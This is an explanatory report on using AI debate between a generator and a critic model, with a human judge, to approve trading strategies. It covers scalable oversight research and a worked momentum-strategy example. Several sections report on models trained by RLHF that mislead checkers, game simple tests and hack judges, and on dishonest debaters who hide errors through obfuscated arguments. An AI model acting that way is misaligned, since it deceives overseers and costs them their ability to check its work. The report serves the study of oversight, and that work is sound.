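# Debate between a generator model and a critic model over trading strategies, with a human judge

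## The problem: approving a strategy one cannot check alone

In AI safety research, debate is a method in which two AI models argue before a judge who knows less than they do and who decides which to believe. Applied to investing, one model proposes a trading strategy, a second model attacks it, and a person decides whether to put money behind it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for AI systems whose work people can no longer judge directly. Researchers have since tested it mainly on questions with known answers, such as reading comprehension, mathematics and code, but a person approving a trading strategy cannot yet know whether it will work.

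In a typical case, a portfolio manager, who decides where a pool of money goes, asks a model for a new strategy. The model returns a set of trading rules, a chart of how those rules would have performed over the past fifteen years, and a page of reasons why the rules should keep working. The manager can accept the strategy, change it (say, by halving the money behind it) or reject it. Redoing the work would take weeks and require skills the manager may not have.

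The trading firm Bracket22 already uses a similar arrangement, according to *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 that draws on a CNBC interview. Brian Kelly, who closed a cryptocurrency hedge fund in early 2025, runs the firm with four AI agents and no other staff. An agent named Desmond develops quantitative strategies, another named Doocy only looks for flaws in the investment case, and Kelly makes the final decision. Kelly said the agents and their computing cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for the old fund. Kelly disclosed no returns or measures of risk, so the case doesn't show whether the approach is profitable. Having run a fund before, Kelly is probably a better judge than many people who will face the same decision.

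### The terms of the decision

A trading strategy is a rule that fixes what to buy and sell, when, and in what amount. For example, a strategy might put 2 percent of the portfolio into each of the 50 shares that rose most over the previous year, and repeat this at the start of each month. A backtest calculates how the rule would have performed on past data. It might show $100 growing to $310 over fifteen years, after an assumed cost of 0.1 percent per trade.

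A backtest usually comes with two summary figures, the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown. The Sharpe ratio, usually calculated per year, is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the volatility of returns. A strategy that earns 10 percent a year with volatility of 12 percent, when the risk-free rate is 4 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low, so a portfolio that rises to $120, falls to $90 and then recovers to a new high has a maximum drawdown of 25 percent. Both figures describe past performance, and a good record is weaker evidence of future performance than it appears to be.

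The generator is the model that proposes the strategy, and the critic is the model that looks for faults in it. The judge reads the exchange and decides. Here the judge is the manager, though in many experiments it is a weaker model. Papers often call the generator Alice and the critic Bob.

### Why human approval fails as a training signal

The manager's difficulty is an instance of a general problem, how a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable AI system. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up a proposal for studying it on tasks where a model knows more than its supervisors but less than a group of experts, who only grade the final result. Trading has no such experts. The closest substitute for their grade is the strategy's later return, which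 arrives after the manager has committed the money and reflects both skill and luck. The methods also remain mostly a research subject. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score it receives in training. Training directly optimizes only the score. As long as people can tell good work from bad, correctness and human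 approval tend to rise with the score. Once the model knows more than its raters, approval can rise without any improvement in correctness.

Wen and colleagues observed this in models that are small and old by present standards. They paid 35 people to check answers about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to check computer programs, with ten minutes for each. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The checkers also became worse at catching errors. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong reading answers that they approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. Some answers rested on selective or invented evidence. The time limits were tight, so a manager with more time might do better.

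In the programming half of the experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed the tests its human checkers thought of. Similarly, if a manager always checked the same two backtest figures, the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown, and the manager's approvals fed back into training, the generator would be rewarded for strategies that look good on those two figures.

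The general name for this is reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as reaching a high predicted reward without a similarly high true utility. Judge hacking is the narrower case in which a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that a capable system could learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and intuitions, among other things.

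Raters may also mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, and training then steers the model away from ideas they do not understand. A fund that trained a generator this way might end up with only familiar strategies, which other traders have probably found already.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. In the easiest, a person can show the model what to do. In harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot performing a backflip. In the hardest, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so one might train a system to point them out. But those objections can also be mistaken and need to be challenged in turn, and the natural limit of this series of challenges is a debate.

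In the simplest version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every destination or weigh every consideration, because the debaters have picked out one line of argument and the judge needs to assess only where it ends.

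Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and a judge can get honest answers from systems far more capable than the judge is. They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which became the starting point for later formal results, but thought experiments would have to settle whether it is true. They also gave reasons to doubt it. A human judge may believe whichever side confirms an existing opinion. The two agents also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other is unable to refute. A fund that pairs a strong generator with a cheaper, weaker critic does not meet that condition.

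### A way to train models, or a way to make one decision

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and over many debates the agents should learn to give answers that withstand criticism. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate this way at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their generator solves a mathematics problem, their critic criticizes the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the generator should win. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both rewards update the weights of a single model that plays both parts.

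A manager who runs a critic against one proposed strategy is using debate to judge that strategy without training either model. The exchange may look the same as one from training, but the verdict doesn't change either model's weights. Bowman and colleagues made the same distinction. Prompting a model to argue both sides can approximate debate, but the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. A trading firm can use debate for either purpose alone. It might train its generator by debate and give the manager a strategy with no debate attached, or it might have two off-the-shelf models debate a strategy without training them.

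Evidence about debate in training therefore may not apply to debate over a single decision, and vice versa. In training, a judge's random errors do limited harm because they tend to average out over many debates. The danger is that the models can learn to exploit the judge's consistent weaknesses. In a single decision, even a random error costs money. However, the debaters haven't practised on that judge, though they may have learned general habits of persuasion in earlier training.

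### Red-teaming, debate and consultancy

Doocy, the fault-finding agent at Bracket22, is a red team, which means it looks for faults but does not have to win anything. The manager decides what to do with its objections. In a debate, the generator and the critic compete for a verdict, and in most versions the generator can answer back. This competition changes the critic's incentives. Under the scoring that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one.

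Some designs fall in between. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, which they think makes it more like a verifier than an advocate. They also distinguish judged debate from a technique of the same name in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, with no judge. In this report, "debate" means the judged kind.

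In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) responded to a question after a talk about why researchers did not imitate peer review, where a reviewer probes a claim that its author sincerely believes. Bowman answered that nobody should assume a model is sincere, which makes the situation more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. This is a good reason to make the critic compete with a generator that has learned to please its judge. The reason is weaker if the generator is candid but fallible, in which case a red team may be enough. Neither competition nor a red team guarantees a useful critic. Elasky and colleagues review studies that found that critiques written by models help people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invent flaws as well. Agents built on similar models and data can also share a blind spot, a risk that 华尔街见闻 raised about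 Bracket22.

To measure what a critic adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. In many experiments the judge may question the model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a situation with the structure of a consultancy. The manager with the backtest and the page of reasons is in the same position.

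Many experiments, however, assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it would in everyday use, where the model argues for an answer it came up with itself. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with this everyday form, called open consultancy. A modest lead for debate over open consultancy is more informative to the manager than a large lead over a consultant that had to defend wrong answers.

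### Argument quality and strategy quality

Argument quality is how well an argument is reasoned and supported, whatever its conclusion. Strategy quality is a strategy's expected future return and risk, after costs. A debate judge observes argument quality but wants to know strategy quality. Two invented examples show how one can be high while the other is low.

In the first case, a generator proposes buying shares when an index provider announces that they will join a major index, and selling them on the day they join. The reasoning is clear: funds that track the index have to buy the shares at any price. The backtest includes trading costs, and the generator has an answer to every objection the critic raises, so a judge who scored the exchange fairly would approve the strategy. But it loses 2 percent a year, because enough traders now know the pattern and buy before the announcement that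 the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of trading.

In the second case, a generator proposes buying the shares of large companies after a sharp two-day fall, arguing that prices are pulled back to their earlier levels. The critic refutes this explanation, and the generator has no reply. The strategy still earns 3 percent a year more than the risk-free rate after costs. Neither model mentioned the reason, which is that some of the sellers are funds that must raise cash quickly and accept poor prices.

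The second case can arise because a model's explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, a point Zhang and colleagues take from earlier research. If the generator found the rule by searching price data and wrote the reasons afterwards, refuting the reasons does not change how well the rule works. But it removes the manager's grounds for expecting the pattern to last, so refusing might still be the sensible decision given what the manager knew.

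In most debate experiments, the researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure the gap between the two qualities by comparing those answers with the verdicts. A manager doesn't have the answers and has to allow for the gap when reaching a verdict. Bowman wanted judges to be able to conclude that one debater had done a much better job and still put the odds at 50-50, because that debater had not made a complete case. A manager who reached that verdict could refuse the strategy or try it with a small sum.

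When the generator and critic disagree about the backtest, the manager can sometimes settle the dispute immediately by checking, or having someone check, whether it left out trading costs or used company results before their publication date. The manager cannot check future returns before approving the strategy. Irving and colleagues remarked that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also left open how to debate a process in which chance enters at every step, since a dishonest agent can choose a sequence of events where each step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. A generator could do this by defending its strategy with a five-year story about interest rates, profits and share prices, and a critic might find no single step to object to.

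## How the debate is structured, with a worked example

Before two models can debate a strategy, someone at the fund has to decide when each model speaks, how long its turns are, which files it can access, and what counts as winning. Several choices researchers have made need to change when the question is about future returns.

### One proposal or two

In the original debate game of Irving and colleagues, the two agents give rival answers, which pushes the first agent to open with its best one. If the question is where to go on holiday and the judge can rank any two destinations, the first agent, Alice, can win only by naming the best one, because the second agent, Bob, would beat any other by naming a better one. In a trading version, two models would each propose a strategy and argue for it.

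Ranking two strategies doesn't show whether either is worth funding, since both may lose money. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters pairs of statements, one true and one false, but nobody can pair strategies that way. They also required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise say the same thing in different words. Two copies of one model might propose near-identical strategies for a similar reason.

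Comparison can also make the judge easier to fool. In a side experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The generator learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit one that saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. A judge comparing two trading strategies might similarly be swayed by a smoother chart.

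If there is only one proposal, the manager decides whether to fund it, and the critic only has to find its flaws. The drawback is that neither model has to propose something better. The manager can partly make up for this by naming an alternative in advance, such as an index fund, and asking the generator to argue against that as well.

### A critic that must attack, or one that may agree

Kenton and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for their critic. One, called "Honest Broker", told it to confirm a correct solution and, if the solution was wrong, to explain the single error that changed the final answer. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, never to suggest that the solution was correct, and, if it found no error, to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. The choice between them matters mainly for models that the fund doesn't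 train, since training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instructions.

A critic that has to attack will always object, so the manager learns nothing from its objecting and has to weigh each objection on its content. If the critic is free to agree, the manager learns something from its agreement, though it may agree too easily with a story that both models find plausible. Elasky and colleagues had their critic choose whether to agree or disagree before the speeches began and did not let it switch sides afterwards. In their experiments, this critic helped some judges but not others.

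*ACE-Trader* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule in a simulated trading system. Its critic searches news and market data, and may challenge a proposal only when current evidence contradicts one of the proposal's stated assumptions. Otherwise it raises no objection, though it may suggest what to watch. The rule discourages invented objections, but it could also exclude good ones. For example, the critic could not object that the generator had tried hundreds of trading rules and reported the best, because no news story would contradict the proposal's assumptions. A fund that adopted the rule would also have to count records of how the generator found the strategy as evidence.

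### How a win is rewarded

In its general form, Kenton and colleagues' scoring gives the generator the judge's score r, between 0 and 1, and the critic 1 − r. A single manager has no votes to average, but could set r at 1 for accepting the strategy, 0.5 for accepting it at half size and 0 for refusing it. The two rewards always add to 1, so the models cannot both gain by going easy on each other. This makes the game constant-sum, and subtracting one half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing which moves are best.

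This rule works poorly when the strategy is sound. For example, if the manager would have a 90 percent chance of approving the strategy without any objection from the critic, the critic's expected reward for staying silent is 0.1. If an alarming but empty objection lowers the chance of approval to 60 percent, the critic's expected reward rises to 0.4.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. This requires knowing the correct answer, which a fund doesn't know on the day of the decision. Zhou and colleagues score the critic later, using what happens in the market. For each warning, their critic specifies an observable condition and when to check it, and the system later scores the warning as a hit, a false alarm or unresolved. If an assumption fails and the critic had not validly challenged it, the system records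 a miss. The system also compares the final plan's return with what the original plan would have earned, because a correct warning can still lead to a revision that loses money. This scoring removes the critic's reason to alarm the manager needlessly. But it works only for warnings about the future, so an error in the backtest's data needs a different check.

In a debate over a single decision, without training, the scoring rule is just a sentence in the instructions.

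### Who speaks when, and who speaks last

Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They also swapped the order in which the judge read the two sides, which gave 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements. They did this because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker when that speaker could see the first one's argument.

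A generator and a critic can't speak simultaneously throughout a debate, because the critic has nothing to criticise until the generator makes a proposal. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer answer first and then held two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The drawback is that each side must wait a round to reply to the other. The generator may spend a round defending its trading costs while the critic is writing about something else.

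When the turns alternate, each reply can address what the other side has just said, but one side speaks last. In the shorter format that Kenton and colleagues tested, the critic speaks last, and in the longer one the generator ends with a rebuttal. Either order is risky in trading, because the critic could end with a new objection that the generator could have answered, or the generator could end with a revised strategy that nobody has examined. A fund could limit the last speaker to claims already made, or have both sides write closing statements at the same time.

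### Number of rounds and length limits

Irving and colleagues wanted the debate to continue until one agent no longer believed that another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than stop as soon as the judge felt sure. In the holiday example, the judge might have felt sure too early twice, before hearing about the passport and again before hearing about the expedited service. Most experiments use a fixed number of rounds instead. *RAPTOR*, by Almon, Caliboso and colleagues, describes a trading system in which one model argues for buying a stock and another argues against it. The debate normally ends after two or three rounds per side, or earlier if the sides agree or neither produces new evidence. More rounds are not always better. Elasky and colleagues found that a rebuttal made almost no difference to the verdicts they studied, and the research group Arcadia Alignment found that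 rebuttals helped with programming and logic puzzles but did harm with formal proofs.

The fund also has to decide whether the exchange should follow one line of argument or several. In the 2018 game, Alice would lose if she answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", because a trained agent should have opened with its best answer and defended it. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a looser design in which the judge evaluates the whole transcript and need not focus on a single decisive point. This makes the process less brittle, but some questions then take an extreme amount of time and effort to settle, and others may be impossible to settle. The looser design suits trading better because three moderate objections can together justify rejecting a strategy when none of them would alone, and because a manager usually wants the generator to improve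 a flawed strategy, not just lose the debate.

Experiments limit the length of arguments for different reasons. Carro and colleagues held each turn to 100 words to keep their human judges' attention. Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, deducting reward in proportion to the excess, because their critic had been winning by length alone. They did not limit the solution. Short limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A hundred words are enough to say that a backtest leaves out trading costs, but perhaps not to show that one line of code uses a price a day too early.

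Tight limits work better if the critic can reason privately before it writes. To save money, Arcadia Alignment ran its debaters without hidden reasoning. The critic often raised several mistaken objections and withdrew them before finding a real flaw. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. A manager who reads three withdrawn objections would probably give the fourth less attention than it deserves.

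### What the judge may ask, look up or compute

Some experiments let the judge question the debaters between rounds. Elasky and colleagues left this out after a preliminary test with a model as judge showed no significant effect on accuracy. A human manager might gain more from asking questions, for instance by requesting a figure that both sides had omitted.

Looking things up is more important. A five-year backtest with 75 trades a month contains 4,500 trades, and 200 variants of it contain 900,000, more than any manager will read. Irving and colleagues handled material of this size by letting the agents reveal small parts of it. Here, the critic could point to a single trade and the judge could look at only that one. This works only if the agents cannot falsify what they reveal, so the fund has to keep the files where neither model can edit them. In Almon and colleagues' system, the agents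 write to a log that they can add to but not change, and each entry gives its sender, time and stock. Such a log shows what an agent wrote and when, but not whether it was true.

The manager could also have an analyst rerun parts of the backtest. The critic then only needs to identify a calculation that would show an error is large, rather than persuade the manager that it is. The manager still has to ask for that calculation, and not every judge would. Elasky and colleagues found that some of their model judges checked the critic's statements, while others summarised them without checking.

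### What the critic may see

A critic that sees only the generator's account can test whether the account is consistent, but can't tell what it leaves out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much this matters for AI scientist systems, which run experiments and write papers on their own. A language model looked for methodological flaws in the systems' work. With only the finished paper, it judged correctly 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. With the logs and code as well, it judged correctly 74 percent of the time.

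One of the flaws closely resembles a common fault in backtests. Both systems that Luo and colleagues examined favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. Test data measure performance reliably only if nobody uses them to choose the winner. A generator that runs 200 backtests over the same five years and presents the best one makes the same mistake, and its chart looks the same as if it had run only one. Even with full access, the model got about a quarter of its judgments wrong. The accuracy figures come from machine-learning research and may differ in trading.

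The critic should therefore see the data, the code and the log of discarded variants. The fund's own software should write that log, because a generator that kept the log itself could leave variants out. The risk of full access is that it gives a critic rewarded for attacking the strategy a much larger number of trivial faults to choose from.

### The proposal

Suppose a fund sets up a debate in which the generator makes one proposal and the critic may agree with it. The critic responds, the generator replies once, and then both write closing statements at the same time. Each turn after the proposal is limited to 150 words. The critic can read all the files. Everything that follows is invented except the research finding about bankrupt companies.

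The generator proposes ranking 500 large companies at the start of each month by how much their shares rose over the previous year. The fund would put 2 percent of its capital into each of the 50 strongest stocks and sell short the same amount of each of the 50 weakest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Whether the market rises or falls, the strategy makes money if the strong stocks keep doing better than the weak ones, a pattern investors call momentum.

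A backtest over the five years to November 2026 shows a return of 12 percent a year at 10 percent volatility. The short sales roughly pay for the purchases, so the whole 12 percent counts as return above the risk-free rate, and the Sharpe ratio is 12 / 10 = 1.2 before costs. The generator asks for $10 million, starting on 1 January 2027. It gives each assumption a condition that would refute it and a date for checking, as the generator in *ACE-Trader* does:

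| Assumption | Refuted if | Date for checking |
|---|---|---|
| The fund can borrow the stocks it wants to sell short | Its brokers cannot supply more than 5 of the 50 in any month | 31 March 2027 |
| Trading stays near 150 percent of capital a month | The monthly average is above 180 percent | 30 June 2027 |
| Strong stocks keep doing better than weak ones | The stocks bought return less than the stocks sold short over the year | 31 December 2027 |

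The last condition is easy to observe but is a weak test. If returns follow a bell curve, the strategy would fail it by chance in about one year in nine even with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.2, and a worthless strategy would pass it about half the time.

Before reading the critic's turn, the manager writes down a provisional choice and a confidence from 0 to 100, as the judges did in Carro and colleagues' experiments. This record makes it possible to see later what the debate changed. Here, the manager writes "accept, 65".

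### The critic's three objections

The critic makes three objections to the proposal. The backtest applies today's list of 500 companies to all five years, so it contains only companies that survived. The log shows that the generator tried 200 variants, with different ranking periods and numbers of stocks, and reported the best. The backtest also leaves out trading costs.

The critic calculates the trading costs. In an average month, 37 or 38 of the strategy's 100 positions close and new ones replace them. That makes 75 trades of 2 percent of capital each, or 150 percent of capital in total. The fund's past trades cost an average of 0.2 percent of the amount traded, so trading would cost 0.3 percent of capital a month, or 3.6 percent a year, which is $360,000 on $10 million. This would lower the return from 12 to 8.4 percent and the Sharpe ratio from 1.2 to 0.84.

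### The generator's reply

The generator concedes the costs and revises the strategy. The fund would keep a stock until it dropped out of the strongest or weakest 100, which halves the trading and brings the cost down to 1.8 percent a year. In the backtest, the revised rule returns 11 percent before costs and 9.2 percent after them, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.92. The generator found this revision by going back to the same five years of data, so the revised rule is in effect variant 201, even though it looks like a good answer to the critic.

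The generator agrees that the stock list leaves out bankrupt companies but disputes that this inflates the backtest's returns. The omission usually does inflate returns for a strategy that only buys stocks. This one also sells short, and a company heading for bankruptcy would probably have been among the 50 weakest, so the fund would have profited from its collapse. The generator cites a study of this effect. *Delisted firms and momentum profits* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found that about 40 percent of momentum profit came from the returns of companies as they left the stock exchange, mostly because of bankruptcy. The backtest may therefore understate the strategy's returns.

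The generator also defends the 200 variants. It points out that 160 of them made money, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

In its closing statement, the critic answers that today's list also includes companies that joined it because their shares had risen, which overstates the returns of the stocks the strategy buys. It adds that shares in a failing company may be hard or expensive to borrow. The generator repeats in its own closing statement that the revised strategy still earns 9.2 percent after costs.

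A manager who judged only the arguments could easily misjudge the stock list. The critic's objection is factually correct and sounds damning, but a corrected backtest might show a higher return. The generator's point about the 160 profitable variants is also less reassuring than it sounds, because all 200 used the same five years of prices and many would have held the same stocks. If strong stocks happened to do well in those years, most of the variants would have made money.

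### Sorting the claims

The manager can go through the exchange and ask of each claim what would settle it:

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The backtest uses today's list of companies | Records: compare it with the lists published at the time |
| The generator tried 200 variants, and 160 made money | Records: the fund's automatic log |
| The strategy trades 150 percent of capital a month | Records: the backtest's list of trades |
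| Correcting the list would lower the return, or raise it | Calculation: rerun the backtest with the companies that dropped out |
| Luck could explain a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 | Calculation: allow for the number of variants and how alike they are |
| Costs cut the Sharpe ratio to 0.84 | Calculation: simple arithmetic, if trades cost 0.2 percent |
| Trades will cost 0.2 percent | Opinion about the future, with past trades as a guide |
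| The fund will be able to borrow the weak stocks | Opinion about the future until 31 March 2027 |
| Strong stocks will keep doing better than weak ones | Opinion about the future |

Checking the records might take an afternoon. The calculations could take an analyst a few days, apart from the one on costs, which the manager can do by hand. The calculation about luck matters most, because the best of 200 unrelated and worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over five years.

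Some claims are both fact and forecast. The 0.2 percent figure is a fact about the fund's past trades, but applying it to this strategy is a forecast, because the strategy might trade shares that are harder to buy and sell. A debater can make a forecast sound like a fact by quoting the record and leaving out the assumption that future trades will be like past ones. Putting a date on the forecast helps because the manager can check it against the record on that date.

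All three objections concern how the generator produced the backtest or what the strategy would cost. Even if the generator had answered all three, the manager would still have to guess whether strong stocks will keep doing better than weak ones. A debate like this is therefore better at exposing a bad backtest than at choosing between two strategies with good backtests.

### The verdict

The form gives the manager four choices:

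- Accept. The fund invests the full $10 million and checks the assumptions on the dates given.
- Accept at a smaller size. The fund invests, say, $2 million. A few months of trading would show a good deal about costs and borrowing, but little about whether the returns will last.
- Refuse. The manager names the claim that decided the matter, so that someone can check later whether it was right.
- Ask for a named test. The manager specifies the data, the calculation and the result required before anyone runs it.

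Here the manager asks an analyst to test the original strategy over the ten years before the backtest began. The test will use the list of companies as it stood each month, include the final returns of those that dropped out, and deduct 0.2 percent per trade plus the fees for borrowing shares. If the Sharpe ratio is at least 0.5, the fund will invest $2 million; otherwise the manager will refuse the investment. Neither model may change the strategy before the result is in, and if the fund is training them, neither receives a reward until then.

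The older data are not entirely new to the generator, because it was probably trained on published research about how momentum performed in those years. They are still a better test than the five years on which it tried 200 variants. The manager's confidence in accepting has fallen from 65 to 45, mostly because of the costs and the log, which were persuasive because anyone at the fund could check them.

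## What the proofs about debate show

In the worked example, the manager could settle some of the critic's points by looking at a few records. Two models may also disagree about a calculation that is too long for anyone to read. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a judge can still reach the right verdict by checking one small piece of it. Some claims about a backtest meet those assumptions, but claims about future returns do not.

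### Settling a long calculation by checking one step

Suppose a generator claims that eight trades earned $800 when they earned $700, and the judge has time to look up only one trade. The rules require the generator to split its total into a subtotal for each half of the trades. The critic picks a half, the generator splits that subtotal the same way, and so on until one trade is left.

| Trades | Generator's claim | True figure | Next step |
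|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | $800 | $700 | Generator splits the total |
| 1 to 4 | $500 | $400 | Critic picks this half |
| 5 to 8 | $300 | $300 | |
| 1 and 2 | $200 | $200 | |
| 3 and 4 | $300 | $200 | Critic picks this half |
| 3 | $50 | $50 | |
| 4 | $250 | $150 | Critic picks this trade and the judge looks it up |

The two halves have to add up to the generator's total, so if the total is false, the generator has to give a false figure for at least one half. If the generator had told the truth throughout, every path would have ended in a figure that matched the records, and the critic could not have won. Three choices are enough to narrow eight trades down to one, and 13 are enough for the 4,500 trades in a five-year backtest.

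Irving and colleagues used this method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, where the judge ends by testing whether a single number is prime. They also proved a more general result: with optimal play, a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if it needed an enormous amount of time. One example is which player wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both play perfectly.

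The proof treats each turn of the debate as part of a logical formula. Suppose the judge H hears a question q, a proposal x and an objection y, and answers 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The generator can win this two-turn debate exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means there is a proposal that the judge would accept for every objection the critic could raise. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and by a standard theorem every PSPACE question has a formula of this kind with a manageable number of turns. Without a critic, the judge could settle only questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found.

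The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must inspect. In their construction, the generator writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the critic points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of s steps, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. About 20 of those 23 bits only identify the step, so the judge does not have to make 23 separate judgments.

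Both results assume that the debaters play optimally, which in general requires unlimited computing power. In the example, the critic had to know the true total for every group of trades. The results also assume that the judge checks the last step correctly, and that the question can be split repeatedly, down to parts the judge can check, so that a false answer at any level requires a false part at the next. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect real models to answer every PSPACE question.

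### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that can arise when debaters have limited computing power. They ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and splits this into two claims, that no such factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

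Something similar could happen with a backtest. Suppose it shows a Sharpe ratio of 6, which both models have learned to treat as a sure sign that future prices leaked into the calculation. The generator lists several thousand steps and claims that each one is correct. A critic that cannot find the leak can only tell the judge that one of the steps is probably wrong, and it could say the same about a backtest with no leak. If the judge checks a few steps, they will nearly always be correct in either case.

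Barnes and Christiano also described how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After repeating this step many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support a false answer.

They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would find any errors in it. Such checks work if the argument is not too long, or if it takes many errors to overturn it. They believed many important decisions cannot rest on such arguments, because experts often know things they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check. An experienced trader's distrust of a strategy may be knowledge of this kind.

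### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One solution is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. The generator writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the critic looks for a wrong step. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, and the judge may have to make only one judgement. The method also allows for uncertain human judgement by treating each judgement as a yes or no with some probability of each. It requires that small changes in those probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer.

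The drawback is that the argument can be very long. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, the generator has to write out a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that a computation may be too long for a model to write out in a form that people can judge, even when the form that a model can judge is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to opening one branch at a time but changes the critic's task. The critic now gives a probability that each supporting claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The generator then has to pick a claim where that probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. The generator's reward increases with the size of the error.

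Suppose one of ten supporting claims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The claim the generator picks will most likely be true, so the critic's estimate will be only 10 percentage points too low, and the generator will earn little. If the generator hides the error again at the next level, the critic will be off by only about 1 percentage point.

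This protocol works only if the honest generator has a stable argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of turning out differently, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.) An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

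The protection against a dishonest generator also holds only on average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy depends on which generator it faces. The bound on the critic's work grows about eightfold with each extra supporting claim at a level, so in practice each claim can depend on only a few others.

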